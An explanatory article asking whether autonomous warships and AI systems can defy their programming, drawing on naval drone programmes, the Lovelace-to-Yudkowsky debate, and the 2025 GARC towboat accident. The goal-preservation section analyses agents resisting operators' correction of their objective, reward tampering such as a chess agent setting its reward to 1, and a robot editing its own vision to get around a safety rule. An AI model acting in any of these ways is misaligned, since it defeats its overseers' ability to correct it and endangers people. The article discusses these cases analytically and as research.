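# Could an autonomous warship abandon its mission? Whether AI systems can defy their programming

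## The question and what "programming" means

An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship with nobody aboard. People steer it remotely, its own software steers it, or control alternates between them. Armed forces in several countries now use such vessels, some of them as weapons, which makes an old question about machines a practical one. Suppose a commander orders an uncrewed warship to stay in a fixed patch of sea, and the ship sails away. Has it defied its programming?

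The nearest human case is desertion. A sailor who deserts understood the order to stay, could have stayed, and chose to leave. A sailor who misread the duty roster or was swept off the deck by a wave has not deserted. With the ship, an observer sees only that it left. Whether anything aboard corresponds to the sailor's understanding and choice depends on how the ship works. Whether the ship defied its programming also depends on what "programming" means, because the word covers at least six different things, and a ship can depart from some of them while conforming exactly to the others.

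### Uncrewed naval vessels in late 2026

The fleets are still small. *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (Sampson, 2026) cites a US Navy official who counted around four medium uncrewed vessels in April 2026 and expected more than 30 by 2030, alongside thousands of smaller craft. The best known is Seahawk, which the American contractor Leidos delivered in 2021 as an unarmed ship for surveillance and tracking submarines. It displaces 145 tons and is 42 metres long, according to *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (The Straits Times, 2026).

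In the autumn of 2026 Seahawk left San Diego with the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt. The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* gives the date as 8 October, while The Straits Times gives late September. The Navy had already sent four uncrewed ships to the Western Pacific in 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*, but 2026 was the first time a medium uncrewed vessel joined a carrier group's regular deployment. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the research institute RAND, told Breaking Defense that the Navy is probably not yet at the point of firing weapons from Seahawk.

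How much people steer such vessels depends on the operating mode. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026) describes remote, semi-autonomous and autonomous operation, and a single ship may switch between these modes. According to a Leidos press release (2026), Seahawk's software by itself follows waypoints with or without GPS, applies the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREGs), and routes the ship around zones that its operators have closed. The release also lists remote control, with backup communication paths. A Navy photograph by Plummer (2026), in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel*, shows a sailor operating Seahawk through a local remote-control system in April 2026. Leidos also says that Seahawk's older sister ship, Sea Hunter, travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from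 Pearl Harbor to San Diego autonomously, but it does not report how often people intervened.

The Navy plans to keep these ships close to crewed ones. In *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, their testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Gassler and Trinque (2026) ruled out an all-uncrewed fleet and said crewed ships would be responsible for keeping command over the uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions. They expected the first of a new series of medium vessels in fiscal year 2027.

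Small attack boats have gone further into combat. On 12 July 2026, three Corsairs, 24-foot boats from the Texan company Saronic, struck a maintenance facility at the Iranian naval base of Bandar Abbas. *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US* (Barrett, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called it the first time American forces had used sea drones in combat. A Corsair can operate autonomously or under remote supervision, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Sea Drones Make Combat Debut in Operations Near Hormuz* (2026). Barrett does not report which mode the attackers used, so the strike doesn't show that software alone has taken a boat into battle. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026) says that Ukraine, which had by then used attack boats to deny Russia much of the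 Black Sea, built them to be controlled from beyond the horizon.

Steering and shooting can also have separate controls. Lockheed Martin and the boat-builder Saildrone launched two missiles from an uncrewed vessel during a Pacific exercise, using what Lockheed Martin (2026) describes as a remotely operated combat system. A ship may therefore steer itself without having any software that decides to fire. The question of whether a ship could leave its station is about steering.

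### Written programs and trained models

Software can get its behaviour in two ways. In the first, a person writes out each step. For example, a collision rule might turn the ship 30 degrees to the right if another vessel is closing from ahead on the right and will pass within one nautical mile. When the ship turns, an engineer can find the line of code that caused it and, if the turn was wrong, rewrite that line.

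This works badly for things people can do without being able to state how they do them, such as telling a small boat from a breaking wave in a camera image. For these, engineers use a trained model, which is a formula full of adjustable numbers that a training procedure sets from examples. A toy version has two such numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂. Let *x*₁ be the height of a bright patch in the image, and *x*₂ the number of successive images in which the patch appears. The formula computes a score:

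score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂

A score near 1 means "boat" and a score near 0 means "wave". Training starts from arbitrary values, say 0.1 for both numbers. The first example is a patch that a person has labelled as a boat, with *x*₁ = 2 and *x*₂ = 3. The score is 0.5, which is 0.5 too low. The procedure raises each number by a small fraction (here 0.02) of the error times the matching input, so *w*₁ becomes 0.12 and *w*₂ becomes 0.13. The score for the same patch is then 0.63, which is closer to 1. The procedure repeats this step over many labelled images. Two numbers are too few to do this well, so working models have millions or billions.

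Training can also use rewards in place of labels. The model steers a simulated ship, a rule scores each voyage, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers so that the moves made on high-scoring voyages become more likely.

Nobody chose the value 0.13, and nobody could say what it means on its own. A trained model runs on ordinary code, but that code only multiplies and adds, and it can be identical before and after training. If the model mistakes a wave for a boat, an engineer won't find a line of code that caused the error. The usual remedy is more training, which may also change other behaviour. Autonomy software, which turns an order and sensor data into course and speed, can combine trained models with written rules, for example by using a model to recognise objects and rules to pick the course. The language models behind chatbots are also trained models, but people give them orders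 in plain sentences.

### Six layers, one departure

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a commander orders a vessel to stay within two nautical miles of a given point until another ship relieves it. The vessel's autonomy software has a routine for lost link, which means the vessel can no longer exchange messages with its operators. If no valid message arrives for sixty minutes, the routine replaces the ordered point in memory with a rendezvous point eighty miles away. One night an antenna on shore breaks down, and an hour later the vessel leaves for the rendezvous point.

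| Layer | What it is on this ship | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Engines, rudder, sensors, radios, computers | Everything aboard worked |
| Code | The instructions the computer executes | The computer executed them all, including the lost-link routine |
| Trained numbers | The values inside the model that recognises other boats | The model picked out boats along the way as it had in trials |
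| Objective | The score the route planner makes as large as possible, which rises as the ship nears the point in memory and falls with risky passes | The score was high, because the rendezvous had become the point in memory |
| Mission order | Stay within two miles of the point until relief comes | Broken |
| Designers' intention | Bring home a vessel whose radio has died; otherwise keep it where the commander put it | Broken |

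If an autonomous warship left its station, an officer would conclude that it had disregarded its instructions, while an engineer reading its log would find no fault. Both would be right, because the officer is using "programming" to mean the ship's instructions and the engineer is using it to mean the software that runs the ship. They could argue for a long time without noticing the difference.

Even the entry for the mission order is debatable. If the commander had approved the sixty-minute limit before the voyage, the order arguably contained an exception for a lost link, and the ship followed the order. In that case, the ship went against only what its designers intended, because they were thinking of a failed radio aboard the ship and never considered a broken antenna ashore.

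Intention is also the hardest layer to inspect. Engineers write part of it down in a specification of what the system is supposed to do, but no specification records everything they assumed. The objective can also be hard to inspect. A route planner may compute its score aboard the ship at sea, where an engineer can read it. If a model learned from rewards, however, the scoring rule may have existed only in the training simulator. The ship then carries numbers that the rule shaped during training, but not the rule itself.

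Hardware failure is a different case. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, describe how it can disable a ship with no crew. The computers that monitor the generators and cooling pumps also depend on them, so a small fault can escalate. Rough seas can shake a circuit card loose, with no sailor aboard to push it back in. They cite the Mayflower, an uncrewed research ship that IBM sent across the Atlantic. Its sensors and machine-learning systems performed flawlessly, but a broken metal coupling on the generator ended the first attempt. A warship that drifted off station for such a reason would have physically abandoned its post, but hardly anyone would call that defiance.

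### Four senses of "defy"

The layers make it possible to pull apart four claims that the phrase "defied its programming" can express.

Saying that a warship defied its programming may mean that its computer carried out a different instruction from the one in its code. A damaged chip can cause this, as can a stray particle that flips a bit in memory, but engineers treat such events as malfunctions. A working computer does not disregard the instructions it is executing, and nobody who understands computers claims otherwise.

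Acting against the specification, by contrast, is common. Suppose the specification requires the ship to pass other vessels at no less than 1,000 metres, but a programmer types 1,000 into a field that the code treats as yards. The ship will then follow its code exactly and pass at 914 metres, 86 metres closer than the specification allows. Programmers call this a bug. Nobody disputes that bugs happen, though people may disagree about whose fault they are.

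The ship in the example acted against an order, or nearly did. That much is established, but people disagree about how to describe it. A sailor understands an order and then obeys or refuses it. The ship's route planner stores the order as a pair of coordinates and a radius, and once the lost-link routine overwrites them, the ship has no order left to refuse. Desertion is therefore a poor comparison for that ship. The comparison is harder to dismiss for a trained model that receives the order as a sentence, describes it accurately when questioned, and then does something else. Whether such behaviour could ever be a choice depends partly on what one thinks free will is.

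The last meaning is that a system changed its own program, which engineers call self-modification. A weak form of this is routine. Code and trained numbers are data in the computer's memory, and a program with permission to write to that memory can replace them, as happens when a device installs an update. A ship whose recognition model kept training at sea would alter its own numbers every day, with its designers' approval. Self-modification is therefore technically possible, but people still dispute whether a system would rewrite its code, objective or numbers when no one had planned for it to, especially to avoid following an order.

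## The argument that a machine can only do what it was programmed to do

A common reply to the idea of a defiant warship is that no machine can do anything except what people programmed it to do. The reply is older than the electronic computer. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed and never finished. She warned readers against exaggerated ideas of its powers. The engine, she wrote, had no pretensions to originate anything, and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". As an argument about ships, the thought runs like this:

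1. A computer carries out only the instructions stored in it.
2. People wrote those instructions.
3. Therefore a computer does only what people instructed it to do.
4. Therefore a ship under a computer's control cannot act against what people want of it.

The first three lines hold for the vessel that left its station after an antenna broke down ashore. Its computer carried out the lost-link routine, which a programmer had written. But line 4 is false, because the ship broke its mission order (at least if the commander had not approved the routine) and nobody had wanted it to leave in those circumstances. The argument fails because "instructed" refers only to the code in line 3, while in line 4 it also covers orders and intentions. Moving from the first meaning to the second requires assuming that whoever writes instructions knows everything that will follow from them.

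Trained models also make line 2 doubtful, because nobody wrote their numerical parameters. Everything in the machine may still trace back to something people did, but this claim about causes can be true even if nobody knew what the machine would do.

### Turing on surprise and learning

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the theoretical groundwork for the computer, discussed Lovelace's remark in his paper on whether machines can think (Turing, 1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machines she knew and had not ruled out a machine that could "think for itself". He added that the Analytical Engine was a general-purpose computer, so if any digital machine could have this property, the Engine could imitate it, given enough storage and speed.

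He was harder on a later version of the objection, which holds that a machine can never take us by surprise. He said machines surprised him all the time, mostly because he had worked out what to expect in a hurry and got it wrong. He attributed the belief that they can't to the false assumption that a mind that learns a fact immediately knows all its consequences. He also had a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict how it would respond to a number they had not yet tried, even though someone had written every line of the program.

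Turing expected his critics to reply that such surprises reflect no credit on the machine. If a surprise comes from a person's bad arithmetic, it hardly shows that the machine originated anything. This reply is fair if the dispute is about creativity, but it does not help an officer whose ship has abandoned its mission. Line 4 was supposed to guarantee that this could not happen, no matter who made the mistake.

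Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

Turing himself asked how learning could change a machine's rules, since those rules are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. His answer was that a learning machine has two kinds of rules. Some are permanent, including the rule for how to learn. The others are temporary, and learning changes them. He compared this to the United States Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while the laws made under it change. In a modern trained model, the training procedure is permanent in this sense and the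 trained numbers are temporary. So when someone says that a trained ship "followed its rules", it matters whether they mean the training procedure or the trained numbers.

### Wiener against Samuel

Ten years later two Americans argued the point in the journal *Science*. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), began by attacking the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that machines can and do go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this makes them both effective and dangerous. The historian Hong (2004) recounts in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener contrasted the machines of 1960 with those of the novelist Samuel Butler's day. Butler had imagined machines ruling people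 at a time when machines supplied only power, but Wiener thought the newer ones had "a certain degree of thinking and communication".

His main evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up factors such as pieces gained and freedom of movement, each multiplied by a weight, and played the move with the highest score. Periodically it stopped playing, reviewed its past games, and worked out which weights correlated best with winning. Suppose it starts with a weight of 4 for each piece gained and 1 for each extra move available. A capture that wins one piece but gives up two available moves scores 4 − 2 = 2, and a move that captures nothing but opens up one extra move scores 1, so the program captures. If it then reviews its past games and raises the second weight to 2, the capture scores 4 − 4 = 0 and the other move scores 2. The same code now makes a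 different move in the same position because of a weight that no programmer chose.

Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and instruction, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. He concluded that they escaped their maker's "completely effective control". He also rejected the reassuring assumption, drawn from the old belief, that people could always step in and change what a machine was doing. A machine may work so fast that its operators understand its actions only after it has finished. He wrote that a bottle factory running for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped it.

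Wiener applied this to war. Nobody could train a machine on real nuclear wars, so a machine built to decide when to launch nuclear weapons would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while sacrificing the country's survival, all without disobeying its code.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program of this kind, replied in September 1960. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". Apart from occasional malfunctions, he argued, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derives from them by following the programmer's rules. He added that anyone who thinks otherwise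 must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

The two men could agree on every fact about the checkers program. Samuel counted something as "put in" if it followed from what the programmer had supplied, and in that sense he was right, because the new weights came from the game records through a rule he had written. Wiener was asking whether the programmer could foresee and control the result, and he was right that the programmer often could not. The weak part of Samuel's reply is the phrase "subsidiary intentions". The lost-link ship derived the destination eighty miles away by following its programmer's rules, so by Samuel's account sailing there was a subsidiary intention of the programmer. But the programmer never intended a broken antenna ashore to make the ship leave. A machine can derive a goal from people's instructions that conflicts with what they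 wanted, and calling that goal their intention hides the conflict.

Samuel did not change his mind. In a later letter to a Professor Masani about a review of another piece by Wiener, Samuel said it was difficult to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so much.

### No second agent inside the program

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, made a more precise version of Samuel's argument that machines have no will. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (2008), he responded to an objection he often met, that building constraints into an AI is pointless because an AI that can edit its own code will remove them. He asked where the AI's decision to remove them would come from.

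He argued that the objection treats programming as giving orders to a person, as if a ghost inside the computer looked over the instructions and decided whether it liked them. He illustrated the mistake with stories about beginners. One student's program for baking cookies began with an instruction to preheat the oven. Others wrote polite explanations into their code because they could not see how else the computer would understand what they wanted. There is no ghost separate from the program, so if an AI deletes a constraint, some part of the program must have computed that deletion.

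For a warship whose software contains a rule to stay within two miles of a point, this means that no mind separate from the software is resisting the rule. For the software to delete the rule, a process aboard must treat deletion as an available action, compare it with leaving the rule alone, and rank deletion higher. Each step requires code or trained parameters, which an investigator could look for.

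So the argument refutes one story, in which a machine becomes clever enough and then, for no reason in its program, decides that it would rather be free. It does not show that machines are safe, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did. He stressed that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, found better moves than its programmers could have written in by hand, and did so by following their code. A program can also reach behaviour that nobody wanted by following its code. A commenter on the post imagined a robot that has the rule "if you see a human, don't exert big forces" and can adjust its own vision software. When a human stands in the way of its task, the robot adjusts its vision until it no longer detects the human, then pushes, hurting the person without breaking its rule.

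Language models complicate the picture a little. When a commander gives one an order in plain English, the model processes the order and produces a response, which may or may not be compliance. The order is an input to the system, like a radar reading, while the program is the code together with the numbers learned in training. The model can therefore fail to follow an order because of what those numbers compute, without any separate part of the system deciding whether to follow the program. Experiments are needed to establish whether real models do fail in this way.

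### Would a ship rewrite its own objective?

A program could still be built to rewrite itself, and a sufficiently capable one might find a way to do so that its builders had not planned. However, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost all advanced systems would protect their objectives from modification, a tendency that appears "unless explicitly counteracted". He explained why in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), using the example of an agent that loves books and is offered the goal of burning them. The agent refuses because it judges the proposal by its current goal, and by that goal a future in which it burns books is terrible.

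The same reasoning applies to a ship. Suppose its objective gives one point for every hour it spends on its patrol station, and its software plans 100 hours ahead. If the objective stays the same, the software predicts 90 hours on station and 10 hours avoiding traffic. The software then evaluates switching to an easier objective, which gives one point for every hour that passes, wherever the ship is. Every course would then score the same, so nothing in the objective would favor holding position. Suppose the ship would drift off station after 5 hours.

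Whether the ship makes the change depends on how the software calculates the value of doing so. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked this out mathematically. In their framework an agent values a choice by adding up the points it predicts for each future step:

value = *u*₁ + *γu*₂ + *γ*²*u*₃ + …

Here *u*₁ is the predicted score for the first step, *u*₂ for the second, and so on, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The ship example counts every hour equally to keep the sums simple. In this calculation, it matters whether the software scores the future by its present objective or by the new one, and whether it takes into account that the change will alter its behaviour.

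| Kind of agent | How the software judges the change | Keep patrol | Drop patrol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Predicts its changed behaviour and scores it by the present objective | 90 | 5 | Keeps patrol |
| Hedonistic | Scores the future by whichever objective it will then have | 90 | 100 | Drops patrol |
| Ignorant | Scores by the present objective but assumes its behaviour will stay the same | 90 | 90 | Could do either |

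The names come from Everitt and colleagues, whose example of a hedonistic agent is a chess player that receives rewards through a text interface. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its objective to 1 in every situation, after which it has no reason to play good chess. The ignorant agent is also dangerous, because it does not distinguish between a harmful change and no change and may damage itself by accident.

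They proved that if a realistic agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original objective, every later version it actually becomes will do so too. The agent may still make harmless changes to itself, such as speeding up its calculations, and its designers do not have to punish self-modification to get this result. Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that at least one ideal way of acting leaves the agent unmodified, while the new theorem covers all ideal ways of acting.

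The theorem concerns ideal agents that calculate perfectly, know what each modification would do, and can make any modification at any time. No real ship has that much freedom. A route planner whose only options are courses and speeds cannot choose to rewrite itself. Omohundro doubted that such limits would hold for very capable systems. He argued that if changing itself served its goals, a system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, for example by building a second program to do what it could not do itself. That is plausible for a system that can reason about its own barriers, but it has little bearing on a planner that can't. It may also be unclear whether a trained model has any stored objective to preserve, since the scoring rule may exist only in the training simulator.

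Keeping an objective is also different from obeying people. Suppose the ship's operators decide that the patrol station was a mistake and want to replace the objective. Allowing the replacement is worth 5 points under the present objective, and preventing it is worth 90. Everitt and colleagues accept that a realistic agent will resist such correction. They add that if designers intend the objective to change as the agent learns what people want, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. Designers can avoid part of the problem by rewarding the ship for hours spent at whatever station its current order names, so that a new order needs no new objective. They would still need some way to correct a mistake in the objective itself.

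### How the objective can fail or change anyway

Even a ship that never changes its objective may leave its station if its designers stated the objective badly. Omohundro described a chess robot whose objective is to maximize a number in memory that counts its wins. The robot can raise that number directly without playing chess. Similarly, a patrol ship whose objective refers to a counter of hours on station, rather than the hours themselves, could raise the counter and then go anywhere. The theorem does not exclude this. Everitt and colleagues note that their chess player might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it gives rewards for games the player has not won.

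The ship's predictions can also be wrong. It might shorten its route-planning code because it predicts that the faster version will keep it on station for 91 hours instead of 90. If the shortened code mishandles strong currents, the ship may stay on station for only 40 hours, even though it evaluated the change by the right objective.

An agent that predicts correctly would still change its objective on purpose in some cases. Omohundro described three. He thought two were unlikely to matter, one in which the objective refers to its own stored text and one in which the objective is so long that deleting parts of it would save useful memory. The third, which he credited to the researcher Carl Shulman, involves threats. Suppose hostile boats keep crowding the ship off its station, so that it expects only 60 hours there. It could add to its objective a large reward for chasing any boat that rams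 it, and let the other crews know. If they then stay away, it expects 90 hours, so the change is worth making by its present objective. But if a boat rams it anyway, the ship will now prefer the chase to the patrol. Haggstrom (2020) announced a paper with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how other agents complicate the case for goal preservation.

An enemy could change the ship's objective by breaking into its computers, and so could its own engineers when they install an update or retrain a model. Everitt and colleagues left such changes out of their analysis, though in practice they are the usual way to alter a system's behaviour. If a ship leaves its station after such a change, its software neither weighed nor chose the departure.

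Finally, a fault can alter the objective, which Samuel's exception for malfunctions covers. Suppose a stray particle flips the sign of the score in memory, so that each hour on station now subtracts a point and the ship leaves. If the ship could then consider restoring the original objective, it would evaluate the repair by the corrupted one, under which returning for 90 hours of patrol scores −90 and staying away scores 0. It would reject the repair by the same reasoning that protected the patrol objective before the fault.

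## How an uncrewed warship decides where to go

An uncrewed warship can leave its assigned position even if its objective hasn't changed and nothing on board has malfunctioned. Its autonomy software usually has several goals at once, such as holding a position, avoiding other vessels and saving fuel, and these can require different courses. Whether the ship stays depends on how the software resolves the conflict.

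Navy contractors publish little about how their uncrewed vessels decide where to go, but the design of MOOS-IvP, a free software package for uncrewed boats and submarines, is public. According to a guide from MIT, Paul Newman wrote the part that passes messages between programs in 2001, and Michael Benjamin added the part that picks the course, the IvP Helm, in 2004. Benjamin worked at MIT and for a US Navy research centre, and the Office of Naval Research has helped to fund the software. Researchers still use it. In *Census-Based Population Autonomy For Distributed Robotic Teaming* (2025), a group of small boats had to patrol around a valuable ship and intercept intruders, and each boat ran the helm four times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

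### From the order to the rudder

In MOOS-IvP, a mission order becomes a set of small programs, called behaviours, that each handle one aspect of the voyage, such as following a route or avoiding collisions. People configure them before the voyage. A route-following behaviour, for example, needs a list of waypoints, a speed, and how close the vessel must come to a waypoint for it to count as reached.

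Once the boat is under way, other programs aboard process the sensor readings and post the results, such as the boat's position, to a shared database. The helm then repeats the cycle that Benjamin (2026), in *Intro to the IvP Helm and Behaviors*, sets out for his students:

1. The helm reads the new messages.
2. It works out which behaviours should be running.
3. Each running behaviour scores the available headings and speeds.
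4. A solver combines the scores and picks one heading and one speed.
5. The helm posts the result to the database.

The helm sends the heading and speed to a second computer, which controls the rudder and engine and reports the boat's position back. MIT calls this arrangement the "backseat driver". The boat's manufacturer decides how the second computer carries out the command. A simple method is to set the rudder in proportion to the error in heading. If the helm sends a heading of 90 degrees while the bow points to 80, a controller that applies half a degree of rudder for each degree of error will put the rudder 5 degrees to the right. As the bow comes round, the error shrinks and the rudder moves back towards the middle. By then the helm has run again and may have sent a different heading.

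Step 2 alone can send a boat home. Benjamin's introductory mission has one behaviour that surveys an area and another that returns to the start. The survey behaviour runs while a variable called RETURN is false, and the return behaviour runs while it is true. Normally the survey behaviour sets RETURN to true when it finishes. If an operator or another program sets it to true halfway through, the boat turns for home with the survey unfinished. The lost-link routine that sent the earlier ship to its rendezvous could work the same way. An investigator could trace the change from a log of the messages, because each one includes the time and the name of the program that sent it.

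### How behaviours compete

Robot designers have tried simpler ways of settling conflicts between behaviours. In one, the robot follows only the behaviour with the highest priority. In another, it averages the outputs of its behaviours, and the average can be worse than any of them. If one behaviour would steer the robot 40 degrees to the left of a buoy and another 40 degrees to the right, the average course runs straight into the buoy.

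The IvP Helm avoids this by having each behaviour score every combination of heading and speed. The solver then finds the combination with the highest weighted sum:

total(*h*, *v*) = *w*₁*f*₁(*h*, *v*) + *w*₂*f*₂(*h*, *v*) + …

Here *h* is a heading, *v* is a speed, *f*₁ is the score from the first behaviour and *w*₁ is that behaviour's weight. With 360 headings and 20 speeds, each behaviour has 7,200 combinations to score. To keep the calculation fast, the software represents each behaviour's scores in pieces, so one entry, rather than hundreds, can cover a broad range of equally safe headings.

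The weights need not stay fixed during a voyage. Benjamin (2024), in *The AvoidObstacleV24 Behavior*, describes a behaviour that avoids a single obstacle. The helm starts a new copy of it for each obstacle that comes near and deletes the copy once the obstacle is well behind. The behaviour scores a manoeuvre by how close it would bring the boat to the obstacle. By default, passing within 10 metres earns the lowest score and staying more than 75 metres away earns the highest. Its weight, however, depends on how far away the obstacle is now. The weight is zero beyond an outer distance and reaches its full value at an inner distance. Between the two:

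weight = full weight × (outer distance − current distance) / (outer distance − inner distance)

Benjamin simulated two boats that approached the same vessel on the same course but differed in these settings. The weight began to rise at 80 metres for one boat and at 30 metres for the other, so they took different paths around the vessel.

A hypothetical example shows how such a rule can end a patrol. A warship has been ordered to hold a fixed position, and another vessel is approaching. For simplicity, the ship has only two options, staying and leaving. The behaviour that holds the position has a weight of 1. It gives staying 100 points and leaving 20, since a ship just off its position can still watch part of its area. The avoidance behaviour gives staying 0 points and leaving 100. Its weight rises evenly from 0 when the other vessel is 200 metres away to 2 at 80 metres, and stays at 2 at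 closer range.

| Distance to the other vessel | Avoidance weight | Total for staying | Total for leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0 | 100 | 20 | Stays |
| 170 m | 0.5 | 100 | 70 | Stays |
| 152 m | 0.8 | 100 | 100 | Tie |
| 140 m | 1.0 | 100 | 120 | Leaves |
| 80 m | 2.0 | 100 | 220 | Leaves |

Staying always totals 100. Leaving totals 20 plus 100 times the avoidance weight, so it has the higher total once that weight exceeds 0.8, which happens when the other vessel is nearer than 152 metres. This threshold follows from the weights, scores and distances together. It does not appear in the code, and the person who chose those values may never have calculated it.

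Small changes to the settings move or remove this threshold. Suppose the ship also has a fuel-saving behaviour with a weight of 0.5, which gives staying 80 points and leaving 20. Staying now totals 140 and leaving totals 30 plus 100 times the avoidance weight, so the ship stays until the other vessel is within 134 metres. If someone instead raises the mission weight to 3 in the original example, staying totals 300 and leaving can never total more than 260, so the ship stays until the other vessel hits it. Benjamin's sample configurations favour avoidance, with a full weight of 300 for avoiding an obstacle and 100 for following a route.

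Moving a few hundred metres aside hardly counts as abandoning a mission, but the other vessel may follow. Even if leaving earns nothing for the mission once the ship is far from its position, it still scores higher overall whenever the avoidance weight exceeds 1, that is, whenever the other vessel is within 140 metres. A hostile boat that stayed that close could therefore drive the warship any distance from its post. The calculation is the same if the ship's recognition model keeps mistaking waves for a boat 100 metres away.

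Designers can limit the problem by adding more behaviours. *Evaluating Collaborative Autonomy in Opposed Environments using Maritime Capture-the-Flag Competitions* (2024) describes robot-boat contests whose organisers required every entry to run two behaviours at all times, one to avoid collisions and one to keep the boat within the permitted operating area. These behaviours could still conflict on a ship, for instance if another vessel pressed it against the boundary.

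### The accident of 23 June 2025

The most detailed account of a real accident, at Channel Islands Harbor in California, includes a rule about keeping clear of other objects. A defence contractor supplied the boat's software, and the published accounts do not describe how it weighed one rule against another, so the invented warship is only a rough guide to how that software worked.

The journalist Katrina Manson tells the story in her 2026 book *Project Maven*, and Isegoria's blog post *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026) reproduces the passage. The book draws on hundreds of interviews. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, praised its neutral tone but acknowledged that readers might wonder whether Manson's military sources sometimes gave her a curated view.

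The boats were part of Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly. They were Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARCs), 16-foot boats built by BlackSea Technologies. The U.S. Navy's *Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC)* (2025) describes work on both government and commercial autonomy software for them. On the day of the accident, some GARCs ran software from L3Harris and others from Anduril.

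According to Manson, support boats were towing the GARCs out to sea. The GARCs' engines were in neutral and their autonomy mode was off, and the crews were not to enable it until the boats were well clear of the harbour. One GARC with L3Harris software then lurched forward. Its autonomy mode had come on, and in that mode it had to keep 80 metres from every other object, including the boat towing it.

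The GARC sped away with the towline still attached. It alternately accelerated and slowed, and swung from side to side in front of the towboat, whose captain had no way to control it. The towboat capsized and threw him into the water. The GARC then turned back towards the towboat at high speed. The captain of another towboat drove his vessel between the GARC and the man in the water, and a third boat pulled the man out. The episode lasted three minutes, and the man escaped serious injury.

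Manson writes that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had by mistake sent a message that disabled a safety lock. The lock should have kept the GARC out of autonomy mode. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. The programme later added a physical button to block such commands.

This account would explain the GARC's first movements. A rule to keep 80 metres from everything makes sense in open water, but a boat can't follow it on a towline shorter than 80 metres, as a line for towing through a harbour probably would be. However hard the GARC pulled away, it would only drag the towboat after it. If someone tied the invented warship to another vessel, its avoidance weight would stay at 2 and it would choose to leave on every cycle.

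The Navy's own explanation was much shorter. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes a spokesperson who said a preliminary investigation pointed to "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The uncrewed vessel then accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. The spokesperson mentioned neither an autonomy mode nor a minimum distance, and the explanation would also fit a boat that ran forward under power with no software steering it. The Navy declined to confirm that the vessel was a GARC and did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

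A Reuters investigation, carried by TRT World in August 2025, cited an unnamed person with direct knowledge who blamed both human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, the mistake on the dock was only part of the cause.

The published accounts don't explain what switched on autonomy mode. Disabling a lock only makes it possible to switch the mode on, and Manson writes just that it had "somehow turned on". The GARC's return towards the towboat is harder to explain, because a rule to keep away from everything should have driven it in the opposite direction. Manson writes that the reasons are unclear. The towline may have swung the GARC round, the software may have been steering away from something else in the harbour, or the sensors may have lost track of the overturned hull, which would have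 sat low in the water. These are guesses, and the published accounts don't show which, if any, is right.

In *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said of the accident that the boat "actually starts coming for the captain". That may well be how it looked from the water, but it describes the boat's course, which the software could have produced without any representation of the captain.

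### A collision and a runaway helicopter

A few weeks later, in July 2025, another Navy test off California went wrong. According to Reuters, one drone boat stalled unexpectedly, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat hits a wave just before the collision and then appears to continue on its course. From the boats' appearance, the outlet identified the stalled one as a Saronic Corsair, the type that later struck Bandar Abbas, and the moving one as a GARC.

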